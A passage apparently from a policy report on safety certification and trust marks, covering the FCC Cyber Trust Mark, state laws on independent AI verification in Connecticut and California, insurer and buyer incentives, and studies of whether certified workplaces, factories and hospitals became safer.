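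Under these rules the FCC owns the mark, and private companies called label administrators decide which products may carry it. One of them, the lead administrator, also recommends standards and test procedures and develops a publicity campaign. In December 2024 the FCC gave that job to UL Solutions and conditionally approved 11 label administrators, including UL. The White House announced the launch in January 2025. heise online's *USA launches IT security label "U.S. Cyber Trust Mark"* contrasted the American mark, which would require tests of the device, with Germany's voluntary security label, for which companies fill in forms and a government office checks whether the answers are plausible.

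No tests for the mark followed. In June 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC began investigating UL's ties to China and paused the programme. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the concerns were UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China. Officials feared that Chinese law could force companies operating there to hand over data.

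Anne Neuberger, a senior cybersecurity official under Biden, argued that the government could simply require UL to test devices outside China, and that UL was the fastest option because consumers already trusted it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program*. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, also doubted that a pause was necessary. Carr replied in November that any administrator had to be "pretty clean" of such ties.

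UL withdrew as lead administrator on 19 December 2025. In its letter, UL said that it had delivered many of the foundations of the role and mentioned "other considerations" without naming the investigation. Another administrator, CTIA Certification, had already left in August.

The FCC looked for a replacement in January 2026 and on 13 April chose the ioXt Alliance, an American non-profit that certifies connected devices. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) states that the government does not intend to pay for running the programme. The label administrators will share ioXt's costs and must help run the publicity campaign. They will presumably recover the money from manufacturers' fees, so the programme may have little to spend on publicity until many manufacturers have joined. But manufacturers have little reason to join until shoppers know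 the mark.

As of early December 2026, no product carries the Cyber Trust Mark. In August the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026) added two administrators but said that conditionally approved administrators cannot authorise the label until they sign a trademark agreement and are accredited for the programme. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, noted on 30 October that the security requirements, test methods and public register of products were still unsettled.

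The programme is moving again, though. In October, Carr put another commissioner, Olivia Trusty, in charge, and she hopes to see labelled products in shops by about late 2027 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). The FCC is taking comments until 23 December on the label's design, counterfeits, complaints and checks on products already on sale.

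The FCC is considering requiring manufacturers to show every three years that a product with the Cyber Trust Mark still meets the requirements, including any new ones (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*, 2026). A committee of stakeholders had asked for a five-year interval to reduce the burden on manufacturers. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, security cameras and products for children.

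Government backing might make the mark more credible, but it also made it vulnerable to a change of administration. A private scheme such as AIUC-1 avoids that risk, and it had certified products well under two years after its owner's public launch. It did not have to agree its tests with a regulator, 11 administrators and the device industry, which saved time but also removed several parties who might have objected to a weak test.

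The Cyber Trust Mark could also confuse buyers of AI products. It covers voice-activated shopping devices, and the tests will include a device's hardware, app and cloud services. A smart speaker with the mark would have passed a cybersecurity test, but its assistant could still give dangerous medical advice. A shopper who sees "trust mark" on the box has no obvious reason to expect that.

### A pass mark or a grade

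The Cyber Trust Mark will be pass-fail, so a product either has it or doesn't. Grace Burkard of ioXt, interviewed by Collins (2026) in *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark*, defends this choice because it makes the mark easy to recognise and understand. She also says that the mark cannot guarantee security.

Johnson and colleagues review earlier research on food and energy labels. Consumers liked seals of approval because they were simple, but sometimes wrongly assumed that any product with a seal was better than any without one. Graded labels had a larger effect on what people bought, probably because people are used to letter grades and red-green color coding. Labels full of information were the hardest to understand, especially for people of lower socio-economic status.

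People may not know in advance which kind of label will help them. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, asked 500 people to use four designs to compare smart light bulbs, cameras and thermostats. At first, participants believed that the labels with more information would help them more. After using the labels to compare products, they moved towards the designs that took less mental effort. A scheme owner that bases its label on what consumers say they want to know could easily end up with one that they don't read.

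Singapore's Cyber Security Agency introduced the Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in 2020, with four levels for connected devices. The first level requires basics such as security updates and no shared default passwords, and the second adds requirements for how the manufacturer develops the product. Independent laboratories analyse the software for the third level and try to break into the device for the fourth. Hundreds of products have received a label under the scheme, while no product has received the Cyber Trust Mark.

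That total doesn't measure only voluntary demand, because Singapore made the first level compulsory for Wi-Fi routers in 2021. The requirement may still have helped the rest of the scheme, because it put the label on something most households own and gave shoppers a chance to learn what it looked like before they saw it on a camera or a light bulb.

Grades are weaker in a voluntary scheme because nobody has to display a bad one. A G label on a camera works in an experiment, but a manufacturer that received a G would leave it off the box. Shoppers would then see mostly As and Bs next to products with no label. Singapore largely avoids this because even its lowest level is a pass that a manufacturer might want to show. But a shopper who doesn't know that the scale goes up to four could mistake the lowest level for a strong endorsement.

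A single grade would also be hard to calculate for AI. Suppose one agent scores 9 out of 10 for protecting data and 3 for the safety of its advice, while another scores 6 for both. Both average 6, but a patient asking about medicines should avoid the first. A scheme could solve this by setting a minimum score for every kind of harm and grading only products that meet every minimum. Energy Star did something similar in 2013, when it added a "Most Efficient" tier above its ordinary label for some products.

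The grade could also show how thorough the certifier's assessment was, as Singapore's higher levels do and as the proposed AI Assurance Levels would for audits of the largest developers. Most consumers would understand only that a higher level is better, but they would still learn more than they do from today's badges, which look much the same whether the certifier read a file or spent a month trying to make the agent misbehave.

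## Rewards from insurers, large buyers and courts

A safety mark can benefit sellers even if households never notice it, as long as a few well-informed institutions reward the companies that hold it. The UL mark on electrical goods began that way.

### How fire insurers created the UL mark

In 1893 William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair for the insurance industry. Electric lighting was new, faulty wiring started fires, and insurers paid for the damage. A year later, with money from insurers' associations, Merrill opened the small laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories ("underwriter" is another word for insurer). It tested wires, fuses, lamps and other products so that insurers could decide which ones to accept in the buildings they covered.

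Fire insurers were nearly ideal sponsors for a safety laboratory. They lost money if it passed a dangerous product, and they insured enough buildings to learn which products caused fires. They also paid jointly, so each insurer was less tempted to wait for a rival to pay. Manufacturers had a reason to seek approval even if householders had never heard of the laboratory, because a building with unapproved wiring could cost more to insure.

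Other institutions later strengthened that incentive. The first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897, and states and cities gradually adopted it as law. For many kinds of equipment, the code accepts only "listed" products, which a testing body has assessed and put on a published list. Local inspectors can reject an installation that uses anything else. Federal workplace rules generally require electrical equipment to be certified by a recognised laboratory, such as UL or one of its competitors. Many retailers also refuse to stock electrical goods without a certification mark.

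The UL mark is voluntary only in the sense that no general federal law requires a household toaster to carry it. A manufacturer without any recognised mark may still struggle to get its products into shops, offices and new buildings, so UL's success is poor evidence that a mark can survive on consumer demand alone.

Campaigners for AI certification often cite UL. Pluribus News' *California nonprofit pushes voluntary AI safety certification legislation* reports that Fathom, the nonprofit behind several of the state bills on independent verification, modelled its proposal on UL certification. UL's mark became hard to do without because of pressure from inspectors, insurers and shops. But no inspector can stop an uncertified AI agent from being switched on, and few insurers or shops require a certificate.

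In the earlier example, the seller of an unsafe product needed a mark worth at least 5 to cover repairs and the fee. If only 10% of consumers respond to the mark, they add 0.9 to its value. An insurance discount worth 2 and a contract worth 2.5 would bring the total to 5.4, so the seller would invest in safety and apply. But if half of unsafe products passed the test, the seller would again do better to apply without improving the product. Institutions can make up for consumers who ignore the mark, but they can't make up for a lax test unless they use their bargaining power to demand a stricter one.

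### Cheaper insurance for certified AI

Suppose an AI agent has a 4% chance each year of causing a $500,000 claim. The expected cost is $20,000, and an insurer that adds 30% for expenses and profit will charge $26,000. If certified agents were half as likely to cause a claim, the insurer could halve the premium, but that $13,000 discount wouldn't cover a $50,000 certificate. For an agent that could cause a $2 million claim, the discount would be $52,000, so insurance discounts are more likely to cover the cost of certification where the potential losses are large.

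An insurer doesn't need to know whether certification made the agents safer or whether safer companies applied, because certified agents cost less to insure either way. Even if the discount at first only reflects which companies applied, it can later make agents safer if careless companies have to fix real faults to qualify.

Insurers need to know that certified agents cause fewer claims, but there is almost no data to show this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between claim rates of 4% and 2%, an insurer would need to follow about 1,140 certified customers and as many uncertified ones for a year. By then, many of the agents would be running on different models. Some losses never reach an insurer, and insurers may record others as ordinary professional negligence, without noting that a chatbot gave the bad advice. Insurers could start to fix this cheaply by recording on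 every claim whether AI was involved and, if so, which version and what certificates it held at the time.

More data wouldn't solve the problem of many customers relying on the same model. If 1,000 insured agents each have an independent 2% chance of causing a claim each year, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year and plan for them. If they all share a model with a 2% chance each year of a serious fault, the insurer might have no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once. The average is the same, but the second risk could bankrupt the insurer. Certifiers who tested each agent separately might miss the shared fault in all of them.

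Insurers can also respond to uncertainty by refusing to cover AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Such exclusions could increase demand for special AI policies, and insurers selling those could require a certificate before offering any cover. That requirement would be a much stronger incentive than a discount. Insurers would base it on judgement instead of statistics, as fire insurers must have done at first with electric wiring.

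### What large buyers can demand

A company or government agency that buys AI for thousands of people can afford to hire someone who can read and understand the assessment report. It can also offer a seller enough money to justify changing the product. If a contract would bring in $400,000 in profit, it is worth spending $250,000 on repairs and certification to win it, even if no other customer cares about them.

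Large buyers can also do more than consumers to keep a certificate current. Their contracts can require the seller to report each change of model and pay for a new test after a major update, and can allow the buyer to cancel if the certificate lapses. A seller that might ignore a certifier's rule on reporting updates is more likely to comply when a customer can stop paying.

Requiring certification can turn it into a formality. Any certificate protects an official who must buy a "certified" product from blame, so the seller has an incentive to get the easiest one. New York drivers similarly wanted an emissions certificate to meet a requirement, and inspectors made it easy to get. A buyer can reduce this problem by naming the certificates it accepts and asking for the full report. Britain's government, for example, has long required Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic computer security,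 for some of its contracts.

California may be moving towards a similar requirement for AI, though so far without outside assessors. On 30 March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that calls public procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*. The order gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI vendors. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) describes it as "legally modest". The word "certification" is misleading, because vendors would attest to their own policies and explain them, which is closer to a self-declared label than to a safety mark.

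American local governments already use self-reporting of this kind. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that grew out of work in San José, publishes a factsheet on which AI vendors report details such as training data and performance. Officials can compare rival vendors' answers, and the contract can make a vendor responsible for what it wrote. But officials can't tell from the form whether an accuracy figure is true, or whether the vendor measured it on people like their own residents. To find out, they would have to run a test themselves or ask an outside assessor to run one.

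### Connecticut's pilot

Someone injured by an AI product may sue the company for negligence, which usually means showing that it failed to take reasonable care. A certificate could help the company argue that it took such care. Courts have long treated following industry standards as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats without working radios lost their barges in a storm. Judge Learned Hand found the owners at fault even though few tugs carried radios, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless.

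Connecticut has written a rule for AI certificates into law, in section 47 of Public Act 26-100, *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The section takes effect on 1 October 2027 and sets up a pilot programme that ends on 31 March 2031. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess whether AI models follow best practices for preventing harm.

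Each organisation that applies to become an IVO, rather than the state, proposes how safe a model must be. It lists the harms it intends to prevent and, for each risk, proposes an acceptable level, a way to measure it and a target. It must also explain how its methods fit with existing standards, such as ISO's, and how it will avoid conflicts of interest. One IVO might accept a serious data leak in one session out of 10,000, and another in one out of a million. If the department approved both, developers could call their models "verified" after passing very different tests. The department can refuse a weak proposal, but it has to run the programme "within available appropriations", so it may not have many experts to judge proposals.

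Each IVO must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change, including a change to its training data, its intended use or the setting in which it operates. This handles updates better than a fixed term would. But the section lets each IVO decide what counts as "material", and that decision matters a lot to a developer that changes its model every week.

A verified developer can use its verification as evidence in court only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage and the case concerns a risk within the scope that the state approved for that IVO. For example, if the state approved an IVO to check whether models give dangerous medical advice, a developer couldn't use that IVO's verification in a case about a fire. The evidence is also inadmissible when the attorney general or a state agency brings the case. The section doesn't specify how much weight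 the evidence should get in a private lawsuit, so the judge or jury will have to decide.

IVOs may also verify protection against data privacy harms, but a lawsuit over a privacy breach often involves neither personal injury nor property damage. A developer that paid for that part of the assessment might get no legal benefit from it.

The rule on evidence has an exception for a developer that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. Read literally, the exception means that none of the rule applies to such a developer, including the ban on using verification against a state agency. *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026) reads it more sensibly, as barring such a developer from using the evidence at all.

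IVOs can lose their approval too. The department can revoke it if an IVO's process is ineffective or misleading, if the IVO isn't independent, or if continuing would be against the public interest. It can also revoke approval after a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, but only if the harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. That condition seems fair, because even a good test will sometimes pass a model that later does harm, but a material deficiency will be hard to prove from a single accident.

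Section 47 does not create a seal, but an IVO could design its own, and "verified by a state-approved organisation" would sound impressive on a developer's website. Another section of the Act prohibits interior designers from presenting their state registration as an endorsement of their workmanship. Section 47 has no equivalent rule for AI developers, although general law on deceptive advertising could apply.

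The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, with help from a policy institute at the University of Connecticut. That is only 15 months after the section takes effect, and in that time the department must approve IVOs and the IVOs must verify models. The evaluation could show how many companies joined and whether the IVOs followed their own rules, but it will almost certainly come too early to show whether verified models caused less harm.

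### California's law

California's SB 813 is vaguer than Connecticut's section and has no end date. Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, after AI Frontiers had described it as a failure. Under the law, an IVO's fee may not depend on the result of the assessment. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of state Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill.

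The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency will consider existing standards and consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Before the final vote, the legislature removed a state commission that would have overseen AI development and designated IVOs, but some summaries still describe it, including the one GovBuddy places above the text.

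No developer has to hire an IVO. The agency must state prominently on its website that publishing its criteria does not endorse any AI system. So California, like Connecticut, hasn't created a seal, and it has tried harder to prevent anyone from inferring one. IVOs must report each year on their methods, funding and governance, but the law doesn't require them to list the products they assessed or the ones that failed.

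In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard the agency identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This rule covers more kinds of lawsuit than Connecticut's, but it mentions only that the audit was performed, not whether the system passed. A developer could cite an audit as a sign of care, while the injured person could cite faults it found that the developer did nothing about.

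| | Connecticut | California |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | October 2027 | January 2027, with criteria for IVOs due by January 2028 |
| Ends | March 2031 | No end date |
| Number of IVOs | At most five | No limit |
| Who sets the level of safety | Each IVO, with state approval | IVOs propose methods and metrics; the state sets no single safety level |
| Use in private lawsuits | Evidence in injury and property cases, within the IVO's approved scope | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
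| Use when the state sues | Inadmissible | No special rule |
| Official seal | None | None, and the state must disclaim endorsement |

A companion law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates the auditors. The agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it is closer to a review of procedures than to a test of a product. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

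Registered auditors must put their registration number in all advertising for these audits. The number is the nearest thing to a mark in either California law, but it belongs to the auditor and gives no information about any AI product. The rules on independence became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit, so a client can still hint at a job.

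Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told CIO Dive that California's new AI auditing laws should help businesses learn which assessors are available. She called the laws a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI supported both laws but would prefer national requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate California auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

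Among other states, Virginia has opted for a study, while Illinois has chosen compulsory audits. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring independent annual audits of major developers of the most advanced AI. Careless companies can't avoid a compulsory audit as they can a voluntary one, but the Illinois law covers only a few very large companies, so a small company selling a risky hiring tool would be unaffected.

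### How California dropped immunity

The first draft of SB 813, from March 2025, offered developers far more. It would have let California's attorney general designate private certifiers. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), if a product was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, nobody could have won damages unless the misconduct was intentional. This protection would also have covered companies that used the product, even if they were negligent.

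The committee imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable. The committee also pointed out that a company using certified AI would have a reason not to look for dangers, because dangers it didn't know about couldn't be used to show that it had caused harm on purpose.

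Groups that rarely agree opposed the draft. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider good standards, and that injured people shouldn't lose their rights if a certifier's standards turned out to be poor. Three advocacy groups said that if an armed AI drone accidentally brought down a passenger plane, its developer would escape liability even if the state was already trying to remove the certifier. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care" and doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies such as ISO.

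Fathom, which sponsored the bill, stood to benefit from it because it hoped to become one of the certifiers and thought only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify.

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace immunity with a *rebuttable presumption*. A court would assume that the developer of a certified product had taken due care unless someone produced evidence that it had not. Companies that only used the product would get no protection. The next version, in January 2026, dropped the presumption, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) gives no reason for the change. But Axios' *Bill spotlight* reports that Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, had already said the 2026 version would change the type of legal protection after input from a variety of groups.

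Dropping the protection seems to have won over some critics, or at least quietened them. In January the official list of opponents still included the Consumer Attorneys, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and several child-safety and consumer groups. The July list, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), contained only business groups. That month the committee announced the "relevant to, but not conclusive of" wording, which is close to what the Consumer Attorneys had said courts could do without a new law.

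Businesses had less to gain from the weaker bill. TechNet complained in January that the bill "lacks clear incentives". The criticism is reasonable, because a developer that pays for an audit in California gets evidence that it could probably have used anyway.

### The price of legal protection

Supporters of legal protection want to bring companies into a voluntary scheme. The academics and other experts who backed the 2025 draft argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulation, and that independent bodies could keep their standards up to date while answering to the government. Freedman claims only that certified products would be less risky than the industry's norm, not that they would be free of risk. He also expects certifiers to appear whatever the states do, and thinks they will work better if legislators set targets for them.

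The Judiciary Committee replied that liability already gives companies a reason to be careful, and that immunity would remove it. A certifier checks a limited list of things at particular times, while the fear of a lawsuit applies to everything a company does. Once certified, a developer would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. Competing certifiers would also be tempted to lower their standards, and each wrongly granted certificate would then both mislead people and deprive them of compensation.

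An example with invented numbers shows how these effects work against each other. Suppose an AI product causes expected harm of 10, and its developer must fully compensate the victims. Meeting a certifier's standard costs 3, plus a fee of 2, and reduces the harm by 3. The developer can also spend 1 on a precaution that the certifier doesn't check and that reduces the harm by 4. The table shows the developer's cheapest choice if a certificate blocks some share of the victims' claims.

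| Share of claims blocked | Developer's cheapest choice | Expected harm | Harm without compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No certificate, takes the precaution | 6 | 0 |
| 50% | No certificate, takes the precaution | 6 | 0 |
| 70% | Gets certified and takes the precaution | 3 | 2.1 |
| 80% | Gets certified, skips the precaution | 7 | 5.6 |
| 100% | Gets certified, skips the precaution | 7 | 7 |

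Certification isn't worth the money to a developer if it brings no legal protection. If it brings full immunity, the developer gets certified but stops taking the precaution, so the product does more harm than it would without a certificate, and the victims get nothing. Protection reduces harm only if it blocks between about 67% and 75% of claims. A legislature would have trouble setting protection within such a narrow range, particularly as the range would differ from one product to the next. The range would be wider if the certifier's standard covered more of what matters, but AI certifiers can't yet test for many kinds of harm.

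The example assumes that victims always get compensation, which overstates how well existing law works. Many people harmed by AI may never find out, or can't prove what went wrong. If developers paid for only a fifth of the harm they caused, the precaution would save them 0.8 and cost 1, so they would skip it even without immunity. Immunity would then barely weaken their incentives. It would also attract few developers, because one that expects to pay 2 in compensation won't spend 5 to avoid it. So legal protection is a strong incentive mainly where liability already works.

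Insurers and large buyers can persuade companies to get certified without this side effect. If they made the certificate worth 2.5 to the developer in the example, the developer would get certified and still take the precaution, even without legal protection. Expected harm would fall to 3, and victims would keep their right to full compensation.

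## Evidence on whether certified companies became safer

An insurer can reasonably give certified companies a discount even if they were just as careful before certification. But a government or charity that promotes a mark to prevent accidents needs evidence that certification made companies safer than they would otherwise have been.

Suppose the injury rate at some factories fell from 4.0 a year per 100 workers before certification to 3.0 afterwards, while the rate at comparable factories without a certificate fell from 5.0 to 4.5 over the same years.

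| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified factories | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Uncertified factories | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap between them | 1.0 | 1.5 | |

The final gap is 1.5 injuries, but 1.0 of it existed before any factory was certified, because safer factories chose to apply. That 1.0 is the selection effect, and the remaining 0.5 is the estimated safety effect. Comparing only the final rates would make certification look three times as effective as it was. If a researcher looked only at the certified factories, certification would get credit for their whole fall of 1.0, although injuries at the other factories fell by 0.5 without it.

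This method, called *difference in differences*, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without certification. Researchers can't test this directly, so they look for uncertified sites that resemble the certified ones and check whether the two groups followed similar trends before certification.

The assumption can still fail. A new safety manager might apply for a certificate and also replace the most dangerous machines, which she would have done even without certification. Factories might apply after an unusually bad year, when their injury rates were likely to fall anyway. Either would make certification look more effective than it was. But if factories fixed their worst problems while preparing to apply, a study that measures changes only from the certification date would miss that improvement.

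The size of the safety effect also depends on what "the same trend" means. The uncertified factories' rate fell by 10%. If the certified factories' rate would also have fallen by 10% without certification, it would have reached 3.6, and the safety effect is 0.6 instead of 0.5.

An experiment avoids most of these problems. Researchers can't force factories to seek a voluntary mark, but they could offer free certification to a random half of them. Suppose 30% of the factories with the offer get certified, compared with 10% of the others, and the factories with the offer average 0.1 fewer injuries per 100 workers. The offer raised certification by 20 percentage points, so certification cut injuries by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 per 100 workers at the factories that got certified because of the offer. Experiments on certification are very rare, though, and most of the evidence comes from comparing companies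 that chose for themselves whether to get certified.

### Workplace injuries

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for today's ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required companies to follow certain procedures, but it set no limit on injuries.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined private records from some of the world's largest certifiers with official injury data on individual American workplaces. The certification records ran from 1995 to 2016. The study focused on roughly 300 certified sites, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. The researchers matched each certified site with a similar uncertified site and compared their records for several years before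 and after certification.

They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification then reduced the total number of cases by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. Suppose certified sites began with 10% fewer injuries than their rivals. After a further 20% reduction, they would have 28% fewer (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). A buyer choosing a supplier would benefit from the whole 28% difference, but certification would have caused only the 20% reduction.

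This is the most encouraging study of a management-system certificate, and it suggests that checking a company's procedures can reduce real harm. BSI, which sells such certificates, goes too far in calling it conclusive proof, because matching can only account for differences that appear in the data, which usually omit changes such as new management.

A larger Danish study found no such improvement. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 that did not, using national accident records from 2010 to 2018. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower than at the other workplaces two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The study also found no fall in the total number of reportable accidents.

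Dyreborg and colleagues offer two explanations. Safer workplaces may have been more likely to apply, or workplaces may have improved while preparing for the certificate. The second would be a real safety effect that came too early for the study to count. But it would require companies to finish most of their improvements two full years before getting the certificate, which seems unusually early, so the first explanation is probably the main one. The estimates are also too uncertain to rule out a modest effect.

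The American and Danish results could both be right. Danish law already requires employers to assess workplace risks in writing, so a certificate for doing this may change less there. The Danish study also concentrated on severe accidents, while the American one counted all recorded cases.

Certificates that aren't about safety can still affect it. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied ISO 9001, a standard for managing product and service quality, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Injury rates fell slightly at the companies that adopted the standard, but total injury costs did not. The adopters' workforces grew faster, which would push up total costs even if each job became a little safer.

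Injuries in the two groups may have been following different trends before certification. Levine and Toffel report that total injury costs rose by about 25% among future adopters in the years before certification and fell by about 4% among the matched companies. A second measure, covering more companies, shows a smaller gap that could be due to chance. If the rise was temporary, injuries would have fallen back without ISO 9001, and certification may not have caused any of the small improvement. If injuries among adopters would have kept rising, certification may have done more good than the results suggest. The study supports few conclusions about safety marks, particularly because ISO 9001 was not designed to prevent injuries.

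### Pollution

ISO 14001 applies the same approach to environmental management. A company sets environmental objectives, trains staff, assigns responsibility and audits itself, and an outside auditor checks that it does so. The standard doesn't limit how much the company may pollute.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied over 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others, even after controlling for earlier emissions, legal record, and the possibility that environmental performance had influenced the decision to join. A companion study of nearly 3,700 facilities by Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified facilities also obeyed the law better than they would have without joining. The "weak sword" is the standard's system of monitoring and punishment,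 so certification may do some good without harsh penalties.

It is less clear that the certificate itself caused the improvement. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, tried to separate having an environmental management system from having it certified. They followed 7,899 American factories from the mid-1990s to 2001 and measured pollution as King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care did. They counted a factory as having a working system if it reported changes resulting from, for example, an internal pollution audit or a formal employee suggestion scheme.

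Factories with a working system improved significantly in the following year. Certification brought no significant improvement beyond that, although most certificates were so recent that an effect would have been hard to detect. King and colleagues consider their results consistent with those of Potoski and Prakash, who did not separate the effect of the system from that of the certificate. The sample left out small and fairly clean factories, because only factories producing waste above a certain level had to report it.

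The factories that got certified tended to be dirtier than others in their industry. They were more likely to have a working system, which is what the certificate covered, but the certificate was a bad way to find a clean supplier. Members of the committee behind the standard had told Congress that it would identify companies with superior environmental performance.

King and colleagues argue that if a standard's practices are useful, the companies with the biggest problems gain the most from adopting them. But as more of these companies get certified, the certificate becomes less useful for identifying the best performers. An AI company with chaotic risk management, for instance, might benefit greatly from ISO/IEC 42001, but its certificate would still be weak evidence that its products were safer than a competitor's. A scheme owner may have to choose between helping weak companies improve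 and helping buyers find strong ones, or else give weak and strong companies different marks.

Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the effect of ISO 14001 on pollution depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. AI certificates may likewise have different effects in the EU, which has the AI Act, than in places with few rules.

### Hospital accreditation

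Hospital accreditation is a form of certification in which an outside body assesses the hospital itself. To qualify for payment from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, a hospital can either get accredited by a private body, most often the Joint Commission, or be inspected by a state agency.

In a 2018 study in the *British Medical Journal*, Miranda Lam and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 hospitals that state agencies had inspected. The study covered more than four million Medicare patients.

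| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Patients with medical conditions were slightly less likely to return within a month to an accredited hospital than to a state-inspected one. The difference in their death rates was not statistically significant by the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Patients were a little happier at the state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

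Lam and colleagues did not follow hospitals before and after accreditation, so they could not tell whether accreditation made hospitals safer or safer hospitals chose to be accredited. The hospitals in their comparison group had also passed a state inspection. If private accreditors and state inspectors each prevented thousands of deaths, the two groups would still look alike. The study is therefore evidence that private accreditation adds little to a government inspection, but it did not cover hospitals that nobody inspects.

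Research from other countries appears more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit, 5 found no benefit and none found overall harm. But counting studies gives weak designs the same weight as strong ones. For example, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that fewer South Korean patients died after a heart attack or stroke after their hospitals were accredited. It compared the same hospitals before and after accreditation, so a general improvement in cardiac care could explain the result. In another Korean study, *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, heart attack patients were somewhat less likely to die at accredited hospitals, but they were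 not discharged sooner or readmitted less often. This study compared different hospitals, so it could not rule out selection.

*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, however, had a stronger design. It compared trends over time and found no significant overall improvement, and some sign that more patients died. The researchers considered whether accredited hospitals had started to receive sicker patients, but this explanation is less convincing because deaths also rose among heart attack patients, who are all seriously ill.

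There has also been at least one experiment, in which J. Warren Salmon and colleagues (2003) studied 20 public hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. Half were randomly assigned to enter an accreditation programme. Over about two years, their compliance with the accreditor's standards rose from 38% to 76%, while the other hospitals' compliance barely changed. However, there was little or no effect on separate measures of quality, including patient satisfaction and the completeness of medical notes, except for nurses' own opinion of the care. The experiment was small and didn't measure deaths, but it shows that an organisation can double its score on a certifier's checklist without clearly improving in other ways. An AI certifier that reported only how many of its requirements each company met would have the same difficulty proving that it had done any good.

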